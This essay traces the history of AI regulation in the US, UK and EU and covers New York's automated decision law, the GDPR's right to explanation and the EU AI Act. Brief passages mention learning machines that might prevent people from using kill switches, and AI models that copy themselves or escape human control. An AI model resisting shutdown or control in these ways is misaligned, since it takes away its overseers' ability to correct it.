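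Regulating AI product by product also leaves gaps. An aviation regulator learns about drones, but no agency is responsible for a system that can write a legal letter, a medical summary or a computer virus. When Britain wanted to test the most advanced general-purpose models in 2023, it had to set up a new AI Safety Institute because none of its existing regulators had that job. This suggests that governments don't develop the capacity to test such models unless they deliberately decide to.

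The officials could have gone further without departing from their own argument. In its comment, the main American AI association suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. It gave high-speed financial trading as an example of an arms race that was already dangerous. Such limits would reduce present accidents and help if later systems were harder to control. The recommendations did not include them.

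### MIRI, Bundy and Hibbard

MIRI, one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, called the report "very promising". It was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This fit MIRI's aims, since it wanted research and had not asked for a law.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, approved for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017), he praised the officials for "wisely" ignoring the idea that AI would supplant humanity, though they had in fact discussed it and set it aside. His complaints were about present problems. Doctors are responsible for their decisions, he pointed out, and cannot simply accept a machine's diagnosis without an explanation. The officials recognised that such explanations are hard to get from machine learning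 programs, but in his view they didn't discuss how to solve the problem. They also said nothing about the personal data that Facebook and Google were collecting, left jobs to a later report, and proposed no way of teaching the public the difference between narrow and general AI. Bundy observed that before AI, every intelligent thing people had met was intelligent in a general way, so they naturally assume that a program that excels at Go could at least cope with driving a car.

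Only the computer scientist Bill Hibbard challenged the conclusion itself. The officials had mentioned comparisons between the promise of AI and that of mobile computing. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) argues that a better comparison is the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard expected people to buy intelligence and use it to become wealthier, then buy more, until ordinary humans could no longer follow the most important policy discussions.

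Hibbard argued that the officials asked for too little openness because they underestimated AI. Their recommendations on transparency covered systems that states and cities bought with federal help. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to search for undeclared systems as it searches for nuclear weapons. His forecast was speculative, and he accepted that publishing how a system worked could help criminals. But his proposal is a counterexample to the officials' third step. A government might well adopt it at once if it expected AI to transform society, but not if it expected something like the smartphone.

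### What long-term-risk researchers told the Commons

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the British government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), gives this as the reason for the inquiry. Members received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind.

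At their first session, transcribed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by quoting Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon and asked how close the technology really was. Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society, said that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, was less certain. He told members that the average expert saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s.

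Blackwood asked Cotton-Barratt what legislators should do. He replied that it was too early for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to create them. But he advised them to write rules for existing technology that would still work after "quite radical improvements" in it, because arrangements are hard to change once in place. For example, a requirement that a person approve every automated decision makes sense for a system that makes 50 decisions a day, but becomes a formality for one that makes a million.

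Like the White House, Cotton-Barratt was against legislating for superintelligence. But he thought the possibility of much more powerful systems should affect how governments wrote ordinary rules, while the White House thought it should have little effect. He applied the same reasoning to weapons. Letting machines decide to kill might look beneficial in the short term, he said, but the line between human and machine decisions could be a natural place to stop, though he added that he wasn't sure.

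His institute and three others concerned with long-term risk asked in writing for a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, when the technique was new and controversial. Her inquiry led to a law in 1990 and a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses clinics. Jennings recommended the same model and contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified crops, on which he thought the authorities had consulted the public too late. The people most worried about AI were therefore asking Parliament for an inquiry that might lead to a law years later.

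### Industry and over-regulation

The trade association techUK warned the committee that too much regulation at this stage "risks stalling or even stifling innovation" and could make Britain lose its lead. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wanted open testing of driverless cars first, and regulation once people knew more about the problems.

But the evidence from industry was mixed. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB complained that standards and legal frameworks were not keeping up with the technology. Innovate UK, a government funding agency, reported a "genuine request" from researchers and companies for legal and ethical rules to plan around. Dave Coplin of Microsoft said the people who built algorithms should be accountable for the results, with the government providing a safety net. Even techUK said frameworks for discussing the legal and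 ethical questions were vital. Uncertainty about future rules can deter investment too, so a company that fears strict rules may still reasonably want clear ones.

The committee decided that it was too soon for "sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but it wanted scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin immediately. It recommended a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, made up of lawyers, philosophers and members of the public as well as computer scientists. The commission would draw up principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the progress of AI. Unlike the White House's proposals, this would have created a permanent body that could take up long-term risk whenever the evidence changed.

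The committee was harsher about the government's performance. Ministers had promised a robotics leadership council in 2015 but had not set it up. When members asked why, the government said "things have moved on". The press release, WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), said the government had no strategy for the skills people would need or for the ethical problems. Cath, Wachter and colleagues later compared the White House and Commons reports with one from the European Parliament. They thought all three covered the ethical and economic issues adequately, but found that none had a long-term strategy for the kind of society AI should help create.

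### What happened to the commission

Within ten days, the Alan Turing Institute offered to lead the commission's creation in a letter from its chief executive, Alan Wilson, to the committee's new chair, as Tech Monitor reported. The government's formal response came out on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed it the next day as a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and soundest regulation.

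Ministers relied heavily on the Royal Society. When a member of Parliament asked whether the White House recommendations applied to Britain, the business department replied in writing by citing the society's study of machine learning and its work with the British Academy on governing the use of data. It did not assess the recommendations. The government never set up the institute's commission, and in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead.

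### The Lords committee

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had more evidence than the Commons committee and came to a firmer conclusion. It found little to no progress towards general AI, and advised that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. It considered existing regulators best placed to judge what their own sectors needed. A financial regulator already understands credit and a medical one understands devices, so each can tell which uses of AI are dangerous. This makes sense for narrow AI, in which every system has a particular job, but less sense for a system that works in every sector at once. The committee had little reason to plan for such a system, given what it had found about general AI.

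The committee did support some restrictions. It said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. That would have ruled out much of the use of deep learning in medicine and lending. The committee also proposed a code of five principles, including one against giving AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The code was not legally binding, though the committee hoped it could become the basis for regulation later.

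The UK government replied in June 2018. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes the reply as broadly supportive, but ministers resisted on explanations and warned against too much emphasis on transparency. They relied on three new bodies. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on ethics and gaps in the rules, the Office for Artificial Intelligence would coordinate policy between departments, and an AI Council would bring in people from business and universities. The government also gave the three bodies the joint task of creating "data trusts" through which organisations could share data safely.

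None of the three could make rules or punish anyone for breaking them. The Lords committee had included a short account of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority in its discussion of the centre, but the two bodies had little in common, because fertility clinics need the authority's licence to operate and companies were free to ignore the centre's advice. The government said it intended to give the centre a legal basis but never did. In 2024 the centre became a unit within a ministry, under a different name.

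Progress was also slow. When the Lords debated the report in November 2018, the minister, Lord Henley, listed a review, an industrial strategy and the official reply among the steps taken so far. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records him saying that the government had named the chair of the AI Council, "which will go on to be set up". He acknowledged that the committee's chairman had given the government a mixed scorecard.

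### The Trump administration in 2018

By then the White House had also restated its position, at a summit on AI for American industry to which it invited technology companies and researchers in May 2018. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser to Donald Trump, told them that the administration would not try to solve problems that didn't exist or fight "imaginary beasts". It would let scientists develop their inventions as freely as possible and remove rules that stood in their way. The summit also produced a committee of senior officials to coordinate federal AI research.

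In practice this policy was much the same as Obama's, with more research, no general law and existing agencies in charge, but the reasoning had changed. Obama's officials thought the fears might be justified but argued that this made little difference for now, so better evidence could in principle have changed their minds. Kratsios treated regulation itself as the main danger, and new evidence about AI risk was less likely to change that position. Both administrations also wanted to stay ahead of other countries.

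### Britain since then

Britain kept the Lords committee's approach after ChatGPT's release. A 2023 government paper again left AI to existing regulators, guided by shared principles. In its February 2024 consultation response, the government said it would not rush into "quick-fix" rules that would soon be out of date. Privacy Laws & Business' *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed* reports that the government also accepted, for the first time, that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems might one day need binding requirements. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the policy.

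That concession matters because regulation by sector covers general-purpose systems least well. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 went further and promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers have meanwhile continued to promote adoption. When a peer asked in March 2026 about plans to regulate AI in robots and machinery, the minister's written answer highlighted £52 million for centres to help businesses start using them. In June 2026 the House of Lords debated a bill to regulate AI, eight years after its own committee had advised against a general law.

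## What happened to long-term risk in the European Parliament's robotics resolution?

In May 2016 a draft resolution in the European Parliament warned that AI might one day threaten human survival. The White House mentioned the same fear that October but set it aside. The resolution Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 kept only the part of the warning that said AI might eventually surpass people intellectually.

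Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the Commission could refuse but would have to give its reasons. The resolution was a request of this kind, and the warning was in a recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons but creates no duty.

### Who cut the warning, and when

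Mady Delvaux, a centre-left member from Luxembourg, drafted the resolution for the legal affairs committee. She had studied classical literature, taught, and run several ministries. She told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* that she was not a scientist but found new technologies fascinating. Her draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It said that if people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control what they had created, and perhaps to ensure "the survival of the species".

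Members proposed five changes to this recital, which the European Parliament published in October 2016:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete it.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the statement that AI could surpass people within decades and cut everything about the consequences.
- Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria wanted to place the challenge to human control "at some future point".
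- Notis Marias of Greece wanted to say that AI could surpass people "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself wanted to replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and keep the rest, including the survival of the species.

The committee approved its report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*. The published version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), said only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This sentence combined Delvaux's timescale with Voss's cut, so the committee had already removed the warning before the full Parliament voted. Parliament did not change the sentence, which became Recital P because members had deleted an earlier recital.

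The amendments give no reasons, and the documents do not identify who combined the two proposals. The committee also removed Delvaux's claim that robotics had the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and a passing reference to robots becoming self-aware. This suggests that it wanted a more sober text, without hopeful or fearful speculation about the distant future. Some members may also have thought that extinction did not belong in a resolution about civil liability.

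The committee's cut did not correct a factual error. "A few decades" fitted most of the forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers, and the draft said only that loss of control was possible, which many researchers accepted. Some coverage still used the old wording after the cut. Future Timeline (2017), for example, quoted the line about survival after the committee had voted.

The drafts also give limited evidence about whether famous warnings influenced legislators. The committee set up its working group on robotics on 20 January 2015, nine days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter appeared. Delvaux's draft referred to sharing the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls", a phrase that also appears in the letter. But the phrase is common, and the draft did not cite the letter. Marias proposed a recital naming Stephen Hawking as a critic of AI, but the committee left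 it out. If the warnings had any influence, it was greatest at the start and faded as more members worked on the text.

### What Parliament asked for instead

When the committee cut the warning, it also added two requests relevant to long-term risk. It asked for a guarantee that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and for research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of AI. Delvaux's draft had asked for research programmes with short-term checks on their results.

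| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing people | Possible within a few decades, perhaps threatening human survival | Possible in the long term | Same as committee |
| Human control | Not among the general principles | Essential at all times | Same as committee |
| Research on risks | Short-term checks to find the real risks | Includes possible long-term risks | Same as committee |
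| Register of advanced robots | Should exist | Should exist for categories where it is necessary | Same as committee |
| EU agency for robotics and AI | Should exist | The Commission should consider it | Same as committee |
| Taxes | Companies might have to report how much robots contribute to their results | Examine a tax on robots' work or a fee for using them | Removed |
| Basic income | Governments should seriously consider it | Start a debate that includes it | Removed |

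The final version, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), gave long-term risk more prominence in its requests than the draft had. It said that people should stay in control, but it no longer explained why they might lose control.

Parliament asked for human control but did not specify a method. Under a model licence in the annex, designers were to include kill switches, but the licence did not address whether a learning machine would prevent people from using them, the problem Orseau and Armstrong had studied in 2016. The annex was closer to the research on reversibility. It suggested that a robot should have information about which of its actions it could undo, which would help with the accidents Amodei and colleagues had described.

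The register would have excluded the systems that later mattered most, because Parliament defined a smart robot as a machine with "at least a minor physical support" and made the ability to learn optional. AlphaGo could not have qualified because it had no body, although a vacuum cleaner that adapted to its surroundings could have, even if it learned nothing. Parliament used the term AI elsewhere in the resolution, but it designed the register for machines that could come into physical contact with people.

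The resolution asked for a law on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that the committee also considered a clause asking the Commission to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. The adopted text has no such clause, although it would have been an easy way to prepare for surprises without forecasting them.

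### Could people understand the computations?

Paragraph 12 of the resolution stated that it should always be possible to give the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life. It must also always be possible to reduce the system's computations to a form that people can understand. Delvaux had proposed both requirements in an amendment.

Engineers could meet the second demand with simple systems but not with deep learning. If a lender's program adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, an applicant can check the sum. But Microsoft's 152-layer image network performed about 11 billion operations to label one photograph, far too many for anyone to follow.

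Researchers were working on partial explanations. In 2016 three computer scientists, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, published a method called LIME:

1. Take one decision, such as a network's label for a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies of the photograph, each with some parts hidden, and run the network on all of them.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the network's answers from which parts were visible.
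4. Show the user the parts with the most influence in the simple model.

They used it on a program that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but had been deliberately trained on misleading photographs. The explanation showed that the program was relying on snow in the background. An explanation like this can expose a bad reason, but it describes a simple model that imitates the network on inputs similar to one example. It does not reduce the network's own computations to anything a person can follow.

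Taken literally, paragraph 12 would have kept deep learning out of important decisions about people, much like the House of Lords committee's proposal a year later. That may be a defensible rule for bail or credit, but Parliament did not say it wanted a ban. In the annex, it more realistically asked designers for tools that could explain a robot's behaviour "even if limited". Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that recorded their transactions and the logic behind their decisions. Engineers could easily record the transactions, but recording the logic raised the same difficulty with deep learning.

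### Electronic persons

Paragraph 59 drew the most attention. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status "in the long run" that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Press reports of the committee's vote quoted the draft, which had given these persons "specific rights and obligations", but the committee's published report had dropped the rights.

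The idea addressed a real problem. Suppose a household robot learns from experience to stack things beside the cooker, and this starts a fire that does €200,000 of damage to the neighbour's flat. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the neighbour would have had to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. The maker could reply that the robot did not behave this way when it left the factory, and the owner could say that nobody could have foreseen it.

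Parliament listed several remedies for the Commission to examine. One was strict liability, under which a claimant would have to prove only the damage and its cause. Another was to hold responsible whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. Owners or makers might also have to buy insurance, as drivers do, and a fund could cover uninsured cases. Delvaux's draft had favoured strict liability, but her own amendment left the choice to the Commission.

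If the robot were an electronic person, the neighbour could sue it without working out whether the maker, the programmer or the owner was at fault. But a robot has only the money that people set aside for it. If its fund held €50,000, the neighbour would recover a quarter of the loss unless somebody else was also liable. If compulsory insurance covered the full amount, the neighbour would not need the robot to be a person. In both cases, compensation depends on the money or insurance that people provide, which is the best reason to think the new status was unnecessary.

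*European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study that Parliament commissioned for its legal affairs committee, had advised members to resist calls for "a legal personality based on science fiction". Its author, the French lawyer Nathalie Nevejans, later helped to lead the opposition to legal personality for robots. In April 2018 she and more than 150 other experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against it.

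The signatories argued that Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots, partly because of science fiction and sensational news. They also saw no legal model that would work. A status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights such as dignity and pay, and one modelled on companies would not fit because companies are directed by people. Parliament had already dropped the mention of rights and could have created a status that consisted only of duties, which weakens the objection about human rights. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who signed the letter, told Politico that manufacturers could use the status to escape responsibility for their machines.

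Delvaux had told Parliament that there was no question of treating robots as human beings, and paragraph 56 of the resolution said that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". Still, the final text kept the idea of a legal status for robots, which was a speculative answer to a liability problem. The committee had already cut the reference to a long-term danger that was also speculative but had more support among AI researchers.

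The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and Parliament dropped the idea. In 2020 the legal affairs committee approved new reports on the ethics of AI, civil liability and intellectual property, as Agence Europe reported. That October Parliament adopted the liability resolution, which stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Axel Voss, who had proposed cutting the warning about human survival, drafted the resolution.

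In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to get evidence and to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A new directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, takes account of what a product learns after its sale, and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The neighbour with the burnt flat would have a much better case against the robot's maker. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone unfairly refused a loan by a program cannot use it.

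### The robot tax and the vote

Members of Parliament argued more about jobs than about machines escaping human control. In the debate on 15 February 2017, Delvaux pleaded for a rational discussion of basic income in case work became scarce. According to the verbatim record (European Parliament, 2017), she said she did not want the debate killed before it had begun. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Kallas said that a tax on robots would kill innovation and drive engineers elsewhere. Michał Boni, a Polish member of the centre-right group, thought it was the wrong time for new taxes or strong regulation. None of the speeches in the magazine's summary discussed extinction or superintelligence.

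The next day members voted on many passages separately. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the minutes, shows that the liberal and centre-right groups asked for a separate vote on the sentence about basic income. Members removed both that sentence and the recital about taxing robots. Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income* counted basic income among many controversial proposals that Parliament rejected. Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate.

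Sources give different figures for the final vote. EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both gave 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary on the European Parliament's website, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The first count is better supported because two news services gave it in their reports of the vote.

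The second set of figures probably belongs to another vote. The minutes list 28 roll calls on the robotics report that day, and the summary's writer could easily have copied the wrong line. The abstentions differ by 65, which is too many for a few late corrections to explain. By either count, the resolution passed by more than three to one.

### The Commission's answer

In a first reply during the debate, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, told Parliament that existing laws on machinery, product safety and personal data already applied to robots. The Commission was reviewing the 1985 product directive and consulting people about liability, and it wanted more testing and experience before designing a legal framework. He pointed to a robotics research partnership due to receive €700 million from the EU. Moedas agreed that legal certainty mattered but did not promise a register, an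 agency or a new legal status.

While the resolution was still a draft, the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that people in Brussels called it far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem eager to create an agency or write a law on robot liability.

The Commission published its own strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. It wanted public and private investment in AI to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and it promised ethics guidelines and help for workers. It appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups to write the guidelines.

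The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the European Commission's expert group published in April 2019, listed seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. A short passage on longer-term concerns recommended assessing them regularly. A footnote recorded that some people counted superintelligence among these concerns, while many others thought it unrealistic. Like the Asilomar principles, the guidelines were not legally binding.

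Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, complained in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel about how it had reached its text. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote that members close to industry had insisted on removing the phrase, and that it was replaced with "critical concerns". This is only his side, but it gives a reason for the softer wording, which the papers on Recital P do not.

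The idea in Recital P also resurfaced in Parliament. A text from April 2020 in Parltrack's *4 Amendments of François-Xavier Bellamy related to 2020/2015(INI)* says that AI may surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term and that people therefore need safeguards such as human control over its decisions. The 2017 resolution contained both ideas but did not connect them.

### From uses to models

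In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, the binding general law that the American and British governments had decided against. It sorted AI systems by what people used them for:

| Category | Examples in the 2021 proposal | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by public authorities | Banned |
| High risk | Software that selects job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps judges | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight and checks before sale |
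| Limited risk | Chatbots and fake videos | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters and video games | No new duties |

Sorting AI systems by use had the same weakness as Britain's regulation by sector. Both suited narrow AI but not general-purpose models, whose developers may not know what customers will use them for. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. EU governments began discussing such rules later that year, and the subject became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

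The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A recital lists possible examples of those risks, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control when a model does not act as people intend. Seven years earlier, the committee had removed a similar concern, about humanity's "capacity to control its own creation", from the robotics resolution. This time the concern was in an EU law, and the recital helped to interpret duties that the Commission could enforce with fines. Developers can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they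 comply, and it lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Some of the 2017 requests also returned in a different form. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, whether or not the systems have a physical body. The Commission created an AI Office within its own staff instead of a separate agency. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, but it does not require anyone to reduce the system's computations to a readable form. A deep-learning system is more likely to meet the explanation requirement than a requirement for readable computations.

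The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risk of losing control of them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. As of December 2026, a company that uses AI to choose between job applicants has another year before the Act's main duties for such systems apply.

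## Which laws were passed, and what did they cover?

In April 2016, the EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data law that also covers automated decisions. The European Parliament adopted its robotics resolution in February 2017, and the GDPR applied from 25 May 2018. Over the same period, other legislatures passed laws on self-driving cars, online bots and the software that cities use. Each of those laws covered one kind of product or decision, and none placed duties on developers of general AI.

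### A right against automated decisions

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It addresses the fear that a computer will decide something important about a person without anybody checking. A typical case is a bank's software refusing a loan with no employee involved.

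Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as race or health. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

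This rule closely follows an article in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and France had a similar rule in 1978. EU legislators did not write it in response to deep learning, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the GDPR. Because the rule regulates decisions, whatever technique is used to make them, it covers a neural network as easily as the credit formulas of 1995.

But the word "solely" divides decisions into those made by a machine and those made by a person, when software often only advises the person. Even if a loan officer accepts all 200 of the software's recommendations each day, the bank can argue that a human made every decision.

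### The "right to explanation"

The Oxford researchers Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started a long argument about what else the GDPR required. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, they wrote that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about you. They cited the safeguards in Article 22 and other articles that entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs affected the prediction, and they doubted that anyone could provide this for a large neural network.

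They also used a simulation to show why people might need explanations even if lenders applied the same rule to everyone. They generated records for 500 imaginary borrowers, all with a 95% chance of repaying. A cautious lender estimated each group's chance of repaying and lent only if the lower end of the estimate's margin of error was above 90%. The margin was wider for smaller groups. When non-white borrowers made up less than 30% of the records, or fewer than 150 people, the lender refused them all, although they were as likely to repay as everyone else.

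Removing race from the data would not reliably prevent discrimination, because a postcode can reveal a person's race. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that a ban on using sensitive data would be ineffective if it covered only that data, and unworkable if it also covered everything correlated with it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, rejected the claim about explanations. They distinguished an account of how a system works in general, such as the types of data a credit score uses, from the reasons for one person's score. Their argument that the GDPR guaranteed only the general account went as follows:

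1. Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a chance to contest the decision. It does not list an explanation.
2. Recital 71 does mention an explanation of the decision, but a recital creates no duty.
3. The articles on notification apply when an organisation collects the data. At that point there is no decision to explain.
4. Parliament's draft had put a right to explanation in the binding text. The final version moved it to the recital, so the omission looks deliberate.

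The fourth point is the strongest, because it rules out an oversight. But the argument did not settle how a court would interpret "meaningful information", which Article 15 also lets people request after a decision. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision contains the right, and added, "But nor is such a right illusory." Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), called the wording a "strange mishmash" that different countries might interpret differently.

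France had meanwhile passed a clearer rule for its public bodies. Under a 2016 law and a 2017 decree, a public body that uses an algorithm to help make a decision about a person must, on request, disclose the data it used and the weight it gave each factor. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council added that officials could not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. This barred some uses of machine learning in fully automated official decisions, a restriction that Article 22 does not contain.

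### What the courts decided

European judges addressed the weakness in the word "solely". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that said it only produced scores and left decisions to banks. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

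The court settled most of the argument about explanations in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and wanted to know why she had been refused.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling required the company to describe the procedure it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not meet this requirement. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

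The court suggested that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell, had proposed much the same. A lender might say that it would have approved an applicant who had lived two years longer at the same address. Engineers can find such an answer by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, so they don't need to interpret a neural network's internal workings. The answer is incomplete because several other changes might also have reversed the decision, and the lender chooses which to mention.

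People in the EU therefore have a right to an explanation, although it took almost nine years to establish. Goodman and Flaxman were closer to the eventual result than Wachter and colleagues, who were right that Article 22 doesn't mention this right. The court found it in Article 15, which Wachter and colleagues had read more narrowly.

### New York's hundred-word bill

James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, was tired of officials citing a "formula" for their staffing without telling him what it was. ArtsJournal's *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017) describes the roughly hundred-word draft he wrote with two assistants. Under the draft, city agencies that used automated systems for policing, penalties or services would have to publish the source code and let people test it with their own data.

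Vacca introduced the bill in August 2017. At the October hearing, a city technology official warned that the bill would give attackers a "roadmap" to important systems, and that the city might struggle even to find the code for some older ones. A technology trade group warned that making companies share proprietary information could discourage local firms from working with the city, Education Week (2017) reported. Most members of the public who spoke supported the bill.

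Another problem was that one of Vacca's own examples involved an algorithm that anyone could already read about on Wikipedia. He said that a family whose child was assigned to their sixth-choice high school had a right to know how the algorithm had done it. New York used the Gale–Shapley algorithm for these assignments. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice and may displace someone a school had kept. This continues until no rejected student has any choices left.

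A family can't learn from those rules alone why their child was assigned to their sixth-choice school. They would also need to know how the five schools they preferred ranked the child against other applicants. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because the code for training a model doesn't contain the parameters that training produces. Vacca was right that accountability was lacking, but publishing code would have fixed only part of the problem.

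*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a report by critics of the process, describes how the bill changed before it passed. One draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system the city used, with its purpose. On 7 December the council's technology committee removed all the disclosure requirements and left only a task force to study the subject. Four days later the council passed the bill by 47 votes to 0. It became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

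### A task force without examples

The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) defined these systems as computerised algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". It called for non-binding recommendations on six subjects, including how people could get an explanation of a decision and how the city could find out whether a system disproportionately affected a particular group.

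This definition did not depend on any comparison with human intelligence, but it was very broad. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) complained that it arguably included internet searches and a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members wanted to keep it broad so that no agency could leave out an important system. Others thought it would make the important systems hard to find among trivial ones. They discussed alternatives for months and never agreed on one.

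The task force eventually suggested ranking systems by priority, according to features such as their possible effect on a person's liberty or finances. This was sensible because a city can decide that bail software needs checking without first deciding whether a spreadsheet counts as a system.

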